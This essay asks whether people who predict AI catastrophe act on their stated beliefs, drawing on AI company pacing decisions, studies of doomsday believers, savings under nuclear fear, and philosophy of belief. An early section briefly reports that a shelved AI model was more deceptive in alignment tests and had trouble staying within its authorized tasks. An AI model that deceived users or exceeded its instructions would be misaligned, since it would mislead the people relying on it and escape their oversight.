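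The warnings are also risky as marketing because they could encourage bans. A company might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, but it wouldn't want a ban on its main product. Within days of Coxon's thread, a British MP wanted to ban "out-of-control" model development, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing a ban on superintelligence.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered the charge by writing that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of everyone surviving, and that he and his colleagues were just scared. At the American value of about $10 million per life, a one-point increase in his own chance of survival is worth about $100,000. If his shares are worth more than that, he is offering more than most Americans would pay for the same safety, perhaps because he is counting other people's lives.

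However, nobody can sell Thomas a whole percentage point of reduced risk, so he will never have to pay for one. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really burn their equity once the listing brought in billions. A more practical test is whether they sell shares and spend the proceeds on projects that might lower the risk by a tiny fraction of a point. Given the value Thomas himself puts on a full point, many such projects would be well worth funding.

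### What the companies have done

The people who run AI companies decide how fast to build, and these decisions are public. In July 2026, employees of these companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have now signed. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

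The letter asks for the *means* of slowing down but commits nobody to using them, so a person who only professed to be afraid could easily sign it. A frightened employee would also sign it if they thought that restraint by their own company would just hand the lead to another.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company with no fear of extinction might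 have done the same.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organizers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cite its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. That decision is the better evidence, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping becomes expensive. The number of signatories is weaker evidence of the danger than it seems, because people evidently signed for different reasons. Steven Pinker, for example, signed although he doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

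Anthropic went public the next day. It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and the closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Staff who hold shares, and everyone who bought them that day, now stand to lose money if caution causes Anthropic to fall behind.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that define it) harder to steal. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the LessWrong discussion *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter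 added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one large training run while continuing its other research. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but gaining even one year would take more than a hundred delays of three days each.

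Another of Anthropic's commitments may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this commitment would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström scathingly compares the company to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

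These estimates measure how much time the world gains, which was only part of the delay's purpose. Six weeks might be enough to protect the weights from thieves even if it barely postpones superintelligence. But the delay would be more convincing evidence of what Amodei anticipates if it had harmed Anthropic. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the rest of the announcement, but they didn't think the delay would do the company much harm.

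A longer pause wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Amodei believes that Anthropic can do more for safety by leading, so he has a reason to avoid any delay that would lose it the lead. A chief executive who cared only about money would also have a reason to avoid that delay. Amodei also says that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". A critic who wants to know whether he means it could ask him now which test result or accident would change his mind.

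## What people did when they expected other catastrophes

Critics who doubt that Dario Amodei or Nate Soares means what he says assume they know how someone who expects a catastrophe behaves. Many people expected the end of the world long before anyone feared AI, and researchers have measured what some of them did with their money. Some behaved very differently from their neighbours, but mainly when they were sure of the date.

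### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Harold Camping, a Californian preacher who ran the Family Radio network, taught that Jesus would take true believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered some of his followers a choice, for real money, between $5 straight away and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, after the predicted date.

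About two dozen of Camping's followers took part, and nearly all of them chose the $5, even when the alternative was $500 later. The economists made the same offers to about thirty Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Jesus to return soon but don't set a date. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few dollars more.

This choice separates what followers expected from what they said they believed much better than an interview could. A follower who claimed to believe the prophecy but privately expected an ordinary June would have given up $495 by taking the smaller sum. The Adventists' choices also make it unlikely that Camping's followers were just impatient or didn't trust economists to pay.

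If a follower needed the $5, refusing the $500 implies that they gave an ordinary June less than a 1% chance, because 1% of $500 is $5. But anyone with a little money in the bank could spend $5 of it before 21 May and still choose the $500. They would lose nothing they could use if the prophecy came true, and would be much better off if it didn't. Savings undermined Bryan Caplan's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky for the same reason. A follower with savings who refused the $500 therefore had no doubt at all, hadn't worked out the best choice, or was unwilling to bet against their faith.

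Refusing to bet against one's faith would fit belief in belief. The paper treats faith as a good that people demand, and builds on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. If doubting might keep a person out of heaven, $500 is too little to justify it. Augenblick and colleagues found that the followers' beliefs did not respond to the price of holding them, but a much larger sum might have had more effect. Two dozen people are also too few to represent a whole movement. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. Sincere belief is still the simplest explanation for why nearly everyone made the same choice.

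People can name a date for the apocalypse without acting in this way. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) describes an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people around the world said the apocalypse would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. The essay gives no data on their conduct, but 8% of the world's adults would be roughly 400 million people, and banks would have noticed borrowing on that scale. Its writer suspects that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, and thinks climate scientists who predict catastrophe behave quite differently.

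Camping's followers and the people in the Ipsos poll both named a date within months, so a critic could know what to look for. Most people who fear AI don't expect to die within a month. The table shows the smallest later payment that should persuade someone to give up $5 today. It assumes a constant risk and a person who wants 4% a year for waiting and has no savings.

| Chance of catastrophe | If paid in four weeks | If paid in ten years |
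|---|---|---|
| None | $5.02 | $7.40 |
| 10% in ten years | $5.02 | $8.22 |
| 50% in ten years | $5.04 | $14.80 |
| 99% in ten years | $5.20 | $740 |
| Certain within four weeks | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

Even Paul Bloom's professor should wait four weeks for an extra 20 cents. A ten-year offer might test his belief, if he trusted the economists to pay and had no savings. It wouldn't test a belief like Evan Hubinger's. Someone with that belief who wanted 4% a year for waiting would ask for $8.22, while a person with no fear of AI would ask for $7.40. But a person with no fear of AI who wanted 5.1% a year would also ask for $8.22, so the answer wouldn't show which of them believed in the catastrophe.

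Camping's followers also expected to go to heaven. In two of the five studies in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who didn't. But in the other three studies, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as being remembered, made the same kind of believer more resistant to scientific evidence of a coming end. Still, planning for heaven is probably easier than planning for extinction. A person who expects AI to kill their family, and expects no afterlife, has more reason to avoid thinking about it, so they might act on the expectation less consistently than Camping's followers did.

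### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Fear of nuclear war is more like fear of AI, because most people who felt it had no date in mind and thought the war might never come. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned from the life-cycle model that such people should save less because they have a shorter future to plan for.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether the fear of nuclear war affected how much Americans saved after the Second World War. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of the saving rate. One measure he used was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards midnight when it thinks the danger is growing. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater.

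This is weak evidence of causation, because Slemrod had only about four decades of data and the *Bulletin* had moved its clock only about a dozen times. Anything else that changed at similar times, such as inflation or the generosity of pensions, could have produced the same pattern. Later years did not fit the pattern. In 1991 the *Bulletin* moved the clock back to seventeen minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been, yet by the end of the 1990s American households were saving a much smaller share of their income than at the start of the decade. Fear of war might still have had an effect, but other influences on saving were evidently stronger.

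Slemrod later compared about twenty rich countries. He estimated that where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four points lower. That looks too large to be the effect of fear alone. If the extra 10% of people would otherwise have saved a fifth of their income, and fear made them stop completely, the country's rate would fall by only two points. Countries where many people expect war probably differ in other ways that affect saving, such as their pensions and tax systems.

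Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that asked people about both their fear of nuclear war and their saving. Those who thought war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings. Greater fear was also associated with less favourable changes in saving and with lower planned saving relative to current saving. These relationships remained after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

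Their surveys are the closest substitute for the missing survey of p(doom) and pensions. They suggest that professed fear of a catastrophe with no date is more than talk, since people who only repeated what their friends said about nuclear war would have had no reason to save differently. But the fear may not have caused the difference in saving. Between the two surveys, Iraq invaded Kuwait, oil prices rose and the United States entered a recession, so a person who was anxious about war in October might also have been anxious about their job, or already short of money, like many of the workers in the Boston Fed's survey. People who have never managed to save may also say they expect a catastrophe because it comforts them to think saving would be pointless.

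A survey can find a small difference between large groups that no critic could see in one person's bank account. In the life-cycle model, for example, a thirty-year-old who sees a 10% risk of catastrophe in every decade of life saves 16% of pay instead of 25%. That drop would show up clearly in the average of a thousand such people.

### Learning that one is going to die

Doctors tell people with a fatal illness that they will probably die soon, so these patients don't have to rely on a disputed forecast. If expecting death reliably changed how people handle money, the change should be easy to see in them.

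Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* examined the estate tax returns of wealthy Americans. Those who died after an illness lasting "months to years" left reported estates 15% to 20% smaller than they otherwise would have been. For illnesses lasting "days to weeks", the reduction was about 5% to 10%. Medical bills and lost income did not seem to explain the reductions. Kopczuk attributes them to deathbed planning, in which people arrange their affairs so that less of their wealth appears on the tax return.

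These people responded to the diagnosis, and those with more time responded more. But even after months or years of illness, their estates were still at least four-fifths of the usual size. They had always known they would die, and many could have saved their heirs more tax by planning years earlier. Kopczuk concludes that they cared about who got their money but cared more about holding on to it while they were alive.

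The study covers only people rich enough to owe estate tax, and it measures what they left behind, not what they spent on themselves. Sick people may also hold back from spending because they are too ill to enjoy a holiday, need the money for care, or want to leave it to their children. A healthy person who expects AI to kill everyone in five years could enjoy the holiday and would have no reason to save for their children. People who fear AI therefore have more reason to spend than most dying patients, if they are equally sure of dying.

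Most people who predict AI catastrophe are far less sure, so people at risk of Huntington's disease are a better comparison. A child of someone with this fatal brain disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have. In 2013, the economist Emily Oster and the neurologists Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported that people at risk rarely take the test before symptoms appear. Untested people made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while those who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

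People who choose to take the test may differ from those who avoid it, so the test result may not explain all of the contrast between them. But the study clearly shows people at a high, well-established risk of early death planning for an ordinary life. The untested were also optimistic about their own health, so their plans fit their stated beliefs better than the risk a geneticist could have given them. It is stranger for someone to state a 50% chance of AI catastrophe and then plan for an ordinary old age, because those plans don't fit the person's own estimate.

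*Denial of Death and Economic Behavior* (Kopczuk and Slemrod, 2005) offers an explanation for why people ignore a known danger when they plan. In its model, thinking about death makes people anxious, so they may suppress information about how long they are likely to live and make financial plans without it.

Suppose a woman with $300,000 learns that she has five years left. If she wants to leave nothing behind and the money earns no interest, she could spend $60,000 a year. But if she denies the diagnosis and plans for thirty years, she will spend only $10,000 a year and die with $250,000. Kopczuk and Slemrod call the result underconsumption. They also consider people who can foresee their own denial. Such a person may spend too much now because she expects to be too cautious later, or may look for a way to commit herself to future spending, perhaps by paying for next year's trip today.

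The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure what dying people spend. Kopczuk and Slemrod suggest that denial may help explain why people buy too little life insurance and make too little use of tax-saving gifts during their lifetimes. Both behaviors could have other explanations, such as a wish to put off paperwork.

Still, few people would infer that a patient who keeps going to work and renews a magazine subscription doubts the diagnosis. Unchanged habits are weak evidence of disbelief after a prognosis of death, and weaker still after a forecast of a 90% chance of survival. This is a reply to critics who say that people with high estimates of AI risk are lying, but not to critics who say that these people don't anticipate what they predict. The patient doesn't anticipate her death while she plans her budget either, even if she is sincere when she discusses it with her doctor.

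### The flood that did not come

Some people have given up a great deal because they expected the end within weeks. The most famous are the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She believed aliens had told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group the day before. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her two most important followers, lost his job at Michigan State University shortly before the date because he kept promoting her teachings.

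The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the believers waited through the night for a saucer that never came. Early in the morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the believers had shunned publicity until then, but now they grew more convinced than ever and set out to win converts. The psychologists saw this as a case of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they have seen or done. Winning converts could reassure the believers that they had been right.

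Most of this story now looks unreliable. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, from a previously sealed archive, and with magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months *before* the date. Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. According to the book, none of them seems to have printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Martin had tried to convert so many local teenagers that parents' groups objected.

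Kelly also shows that the psychologists interpreted similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, yet the book describes that period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the group's new energy.

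The researchers also changed what they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had burned every bridge and turned his back on the world, and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

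Laughead's reply sounds like belief in belief, since he gave the consequences of doubting as a reason not to doubt. He even said he would have no doubts if the group had to tell the press the next day that it had been wrong. But he was trying to comfort a man who seemed to be in despair, and people comforting someone often sound surer than they are. He had just admitted that his own faith had wavered in recent months.

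The group's actions before the date are better evidence of what its members expected. The followers ran outside several times because Martin told them a saucer was about to land in her garden, and Kelly describes them as stunned when the aliens did not arrive. Martin had to improvise an excuse in the middle of the night, whereas the owner of the invisible dragon has one ready before anyone runs a test.

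According to Kelly, Martin later recanted, and the group soon broke up. Several later studies of failed prophecies also at least partly contradict the book's account. One followed a group of Pentecostals who kept their beliefs but did not seek converts. Another found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment. Kelly also thinks scholars have overestimated how often such movements survive, because surviving groups are easier to study than vanished ones.

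Kelly may overstate how completely the followers gave up their beliefs, since he notes that some stayed in the wider UFO community. SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, which says that Kelly clearly exposes many ethical breaches but has not convinced everyone that he overturns the classic account. The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on many later experiments, so a flawed account of Martin's group would not by itself refute it.

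Rationalist writers have also relied on the classic account. The LessWrong post *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* points out that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", an essay arguing that groups can become more extreme after a setback because the doubters leave first. Martin's group is no longer good enough evidence that people with high estimates of AI risk will become more fervent when a predicted year passes without catastrophe. Most of these people also won't face a failed prediction as Martin did, since someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe expects a decade without one.

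### Americans who expect the end in their lifetime

Many people vaguely expect the world to end, though small groups that set a date for it are unusual. In March 2026, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues published *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

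The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five dimensions of belief. Billet's team then randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They asked how severe the person thought this risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also asked whether the person would support three extreme responses: devoting 10% of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. The table combines the results described by the researchers and journalists.

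| Dimension | What it measures | People who scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | how soon the end will come | saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Human cause | whether people will bring it about | saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Divine cause | whether God or another supernatural force will | gave less support to extreme action |
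| Personal control | how much influence the person has over it | tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | whether the end will be good or bad | (if they thought it good) tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these beliefs account for about 15% of the differences between people in perceived severity and about 16% in tolerance of risk. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, though most of the differences remain unexplained. The study can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, notes that the patterns remained when the team allowed for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

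The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, because someone who looks forward to the end has little reason to support drastic measures to prevent it. Martial law and revolution may appeal to some people for their own sake. If so, support for "extreme action" partly measures a taste for upheaval and is a poor guide to how much someone wants to reduce a risk.

UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* suggests that the study's most significant finding may be how such beliefs "translate into action ...", but the study measured only attitudes. Respondents could support spending a tenth of GDP on a risk without paying anything themselves, whereas Camping's followers gave up their own money. The study therefore can't show whether people who say the end is near act on that belief.

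It is also weak evidence about AI, because only about 280 people were assigned to the technological risks, and that category covered disinformation as well as AI. The results do suggest that a critic should ask what a person thinks will cause the catastrophe before deciding how a believer would act. Someone who blames human beings has a reason to support prevention, while someone who thinks the end is equally close but leaves it to God may see no point. Camping's followers had nothing to prevent, so they are a poor guide to whether people who fear AI, nearly all of whom blame human beings, would campaign.

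The 28.9% who expect the world to end in their lifetime are a problem for anyone who uses the argument from behaviour against people with high estimates. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives the respondents' average age as 50, so a typical respondent might have about thirty years left. Someone who says the world will end in that time presumably thinks it more likely than not, which implies an annual hazard of at least 2.3%, more than twice the lower end of Hubinger's estimate. Some of them don't mean extinction. Billet told DW that people may mean the collapse of civilisation or a change that leads to a utopia, and a person could need a pension in either case.

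But even if only a third of them mean that everyone will die, about one American adult in ten states a higher yearly risk of extinction than Hubinger does, assuming the sample is typical of the country. Few of them can have stopped saving or quit their jobs because of it, or employers and pension funds would have noticed. Either millions of Americans don't anticipate what they say they believe, or people who do anticipate it often lead ordinary lives. Offering them a choice between $5 today and $500 next month couldn't show which is true, because hardly any of them expect the end by then.

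## Why words and acts differ, and how to tell the causes apart

Millions of Americans say the world will end in their lifetime, yet keep working and saving for retirement. Whether they really believe the world will end depends partly on what belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Philosophers would also disagree about whether someone believes their own estimate of a 50% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years if they live as before.

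### What counts as believing

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey treated belief as a readiness to act. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he imagines a walker who has picked a road at a crossroads and isn't sure it is the right one. Across the fields he sees somebody who could tell him the way. The distance he would go to ask measures his doubt. If c is the cost of the longest detour he would make, and L is what he would lose by following the wrong road, then

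his probability of being on the wrong road = c / L

A walker who would spend at most 12 minutes to avoid losing an hour thinks there is a 20% chance he has gone the wrong way.

Ramsey, then, judges a belief by what the person would do. If they turn down an easy precaution that would be well worth taking at 50%, they don't believe the chance is 50%, whatever they say. But a walker with nobody to ask keeps walking, however much he doubts his route. A critic who follows Ramsey has to find a choice that a 50% risk would change before concluding anything from the fact that someone's life hasn't changed.

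In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel thinks some people are in between believing and not believing. One of his invented examples is Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but who trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Schwitzgebel compares asking whether Kaipeng believes death is not bad to asking whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. A yes or no may be enough for some purposes, but a careful answer would give the man's height.

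A careful answer about the person who says 50% would likewise describe what they do. They might argue for a treaty and lie awake after reading the news, but plan their finances as their parents did. A journalist who wants to know which side this person would take in a debate can say that they believe in the danger, while their husband, who wants to know whether the family budget will change, can say that they don't.

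Schwitzgebel accepts that people can have an excuse for not acting on a belief. A skater who believes the ice is thin, for example, might not warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. But Schwitzgebel thinks there must be limits, because if every exception had an excuse, no conduct could be evidence that someone lacks a belief. Roughly, he would reject an excuse if allowing it made generalizations about how believers behave useless.

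In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) distinguishes belief from an automatic response she calls *alief*. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. Some still cling to the side, because the sight of the drop sets off fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She knew the wallet was at home and was thinking about its absence as she searched.

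Someone who predicts catastrophe could be in the opposite position to the visitors, believing there is danger but alieving that they are safe, because their kitchen and street look as they always have. Gendler would probably conclude that they do believe the 50%. This explains well why they stay calm, but not why they save for a pension. Gendler expects people to bet according to their beliefs, so an alief shouldn't decide how someone fills in a pension form after a week's thought. Schwitzgebel also doubts that belief and alief can be separated so neatly, since habits often respond to evidence and considered judgements often don't.

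Van Leeuwen argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014) that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes. A *factual belief*, such as the belief that there are almonds in the cupboard, guides a person in every setting, serves as a basis for other conclusions, and tends to disappear when the evidence goes against it. A *religious credence* generally lacks these features. People feel that they ought to hold it, invent further details freely, and defer to special authorities about it. In one study of people who left cults, a conflict of values, such as learning that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

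An experiment with Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, which Van Leeuwen describes in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, shows the importance of setting most clearly. All of the shopkeepers who chose while the call to prayer was audible picked the most charitable option, but fewer than half of those who chose in the twenty minutes afterwards did.

Van Leeuwen was writing about religion, but the same questions apply to AI. A person's 50% estimate resembles what he calls a credence if they use it on panels and in forum debates but never when booking a holiday or choosing a mortgage. It also resembles one if a scandal involving a leading pessimist could lower it but no technical result could.

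Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, replies that people also rely on ordinary factual beliefs in some settings and not others. Adults who studied mechanics at college, for example, fall back on naive ideas about motion. Levy thinks a belief guides behavior when it is intuitive, which depends largely on how easily people can think with it. Van Leeuwen answers that "God is watching" is easy to think with, but believers neglect it for most of the week. A review of his later book *Religion as Make-Believe* notes that he has no systematic evidence of how many believers have the attitude he describes.

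Levy's explanation seems more convincing for AI than for God. Anyone can understand "AI may kill everyone", but to work out how much money to save in light of it, a person has to convert a 50% chance within ten years into a yearly risk and put that into a formula. Someone who gives a 50% chance and lives as before may hold an ordinary factual belief whose consequences they have never worked out.

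Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, suggests instead that a person's degree of belief may change with the setting, so that they put the chance of catastrophe at 50% at a conference and far lower at the bank. Schwitzgebel objects that we then can't say what the person believes when they are in neither setting, such as while mowing the lawn.

*Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of about 0.17 between beliefs and behaviour, which means that beliefs account for about 3% of the differences in what people do. For environmental behaviour, the correlation is only 0.07. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behaviour only when a person infers an action from it, and that long chains of inference fail more often than short ones. The prediction about length still needs testing. If it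 is right, "this vaccine will protect my family" should change more behaviour than "superintelligence would be uncontrollable", which is several steps away from anything a person could do right away.

Most people will say that someone believes something even when that person's conduct doesn't match it. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues told more than 5,000 people in 22 countries about Don, who says after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. 91% of participants said Don believed this when he also refused to eat or sleep beside her, and 80% said so when he went on living with her as before. The study used a single story about an unusual delusion, and participants couldn't answer "in between", but it suggests that a critic who says "they don't really believe it" is using a stricter sense of "believe" than many listeners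 do.

### Seven explanations

A critic who has found a real mismatch between a person's words and acts still has to explain it. There are at least seven possible causes, and several can be true of the same person. Two apply only to certain kinds of conduct, so it helps to ask first what the person would have given up by acting.

*Weak will* can explain why people don't make the sacrifices they think they should. A person may believe they should leave a comfortable job to work on AI safety, and put it off every year. But weak will can't explain why someone keeps saving for an old age they don't expect to reach, because spending more on themselves takes no willpower. *A considered view that nothing useful can be done* explains why a person doesn't campaign or donate, but it doesn't explain why they keep saving either.

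A critic can test for weak will by suggesting a commitment that starts later, such as a monthly donation beginning next year. Someone who wants to act but keeps failing has a reason to accept. Someone who thinks nothing would help will refuse, but should be able to say which options they considered and what kind of plan they would support. If such a plan appears, they should become interested.

*Social convention* can explain almost any ordinary behaviour. Most people plan for a normal future by following a familiar path through a degree, a career, a house and a pension. People who expect a catastrophe have to work out their own plan, defend it to their families and perhaps lose an employer's trust. Those who want to persuade officials have a further reason to look ordinary. Officials are less likely to listen to a campaigner who has cashed in his pension to prepare for disaster, though a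 sceptic may call him insincere if he hasn't.

Convention is a more plausible explanation for a gap between words and acts when conforming requires little sacrifice. In the savings example, a 10% risk over the next ten years made little difference to how much a thirty-year-old should save, and she could well have cared more about avoiding one awkward conversation. At a 50% risk, she had reason to save nothing, so convention would explain her setting aside a quarter of her pay every year only if she cared a great deal about looking normal.

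The best test of this explanation is what people do when nobody is watching. If convention is holding a person back, they should act on their estimate in private, perhaps by spending down their savings. If they are instead *saying it for standing in a group*, they will make sacrifices that colleagues can see but leave their savings alone. They may also drop the claim when talking to a friend outside the group.

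Belief in belief is harder to detect from what people say in private, because they tell themselves the same thing they tell everyone else. Better tests are to check whether they make excuses in advance for evidence against the belief, or to ask them for a prediction about next year. The request should interest someone who expects the catastrophe, but feel threatening to someone who only believes in believing it.

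A person with *a belief not yet felt* can make such predictions and may even bet on them, but the danger has no emotional force. *Making Sense of the Death Race* contrasts this with the way people believe in looking for traffic before they cross a street. A vivid incident may then change the person's conduct without changing their estimate much. The forum writer who came to feel the risk in the summer of 2026 doesn't quite fit this pattern, because they had also doubted the more extreme scenarios.

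The last explanation is *deference to other people's lower estimates when acting*, which may not be a mistake. Suppose a researcher's own impression is that catastrophe is 50% likely, but she considers nine colleagues who say 5% to be equally good judges. She could reasonably plan on the average of the ten estimates, 9.5%. Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar adjustment in public. A critic can ask such a person which figure they would use for a decision, preferably before mentioning any decision they have made.

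The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation. These patterns follow from how the explanations work, and nobody seems to have tested them on people with high estimates.

| Explanation | In private | After alarming news | Asked to predict a near event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in belief | says the same, does nothing different | explains why nothing need change | avoids it, or has an excuse ready |
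| Standing in a group | may drop the claim | waits to see what the group says | repeats the group's prediction |
| Not yet felt | says the same, feels little | may suddenly act | predicts readily |
| Weak will | admits they should do more | makes a resolution, then slips | predicts readily |
| Convention | acts on the estimate where nobody sees | makes more hidden changes | predicts readily |
| Deference | gives a second, lower figure | moves when trusted people move | uses the lower figure |
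| Nothing useful can be done | can list the options they rejected | acts if the news offers a useful option | predicts readily |

### An invented case

Lena, a thirty-year-old physiotherapist, tells her friends that her p(doom) is 50%. A critic who wants to know whether she believes it should first find out what she means. She says she means an unconditional 50% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036, and that the danger will have passed if it hasn't happened by then.

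Next, the critic writes down what the physiotherapist would do if she believed it. The physiotherapist has the same pay and prospects as the thirty-year-old in the savings example. She expects ordinary returns on her investments and thinks people will still need physiotherapists, so she has no special reason to save. In the model, she saves nothing this year if she puts the risk at 50%, 22% of her pay if she puts it at 10%, and 25% if she sees no risk. The critic decides in advance that saving less than 10% of her pay will support the physiotherapist's claim and saving more than 20% will count against it.

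Lena saves 23%, which doesn't fit her stated estimate of 50% but would fit an estimate of 10% or zero. Weak will and a sense of futility can't explain why she saves so much. She probably isn't saying 50% to gain status, because she tells the same figure to her sister, who finds the subject silly, and has never mentioned it at work.

Four explanations are left, and the critic starts by giving each a 25% chance. The first three rows of the table give invented figures for how likely Lena would be to do each thing if a given explanation were true. The last row comes from multiplying the three figures in each column and scaling the results to add up to 100%.

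| What the critic learns | Belief in belief | Not yet felt | Convention | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She names an event she expects by 2028 and bets $20 on it | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Her savings are in an account that nobody else sees | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Asked for a figure to plan on, she says about 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Probability of the explanation | 2% | 19% | 2% | 77% |

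The third answer matters most. Lena gave it before the critic mentioned savings, so she is unlikely to have made it up to excuse them. The 77% figure is probably too high because the multiplication treats the three facts as independent.

Lena most likely believes, in the sense that guides conduct, that AI has about a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2036. Her 50% is a sincere impression, but she doesn't trust it enough to plan on it. Calling her a fraud would be wrong, though her friends would be better informed if she gave them both figures. The critic should revise this conclusion if she uses 10% for her own savings but 50% when urging other people to quit their jobs, because deferring to other people's estimates would lower the figure in both cases.

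### Common mistakes

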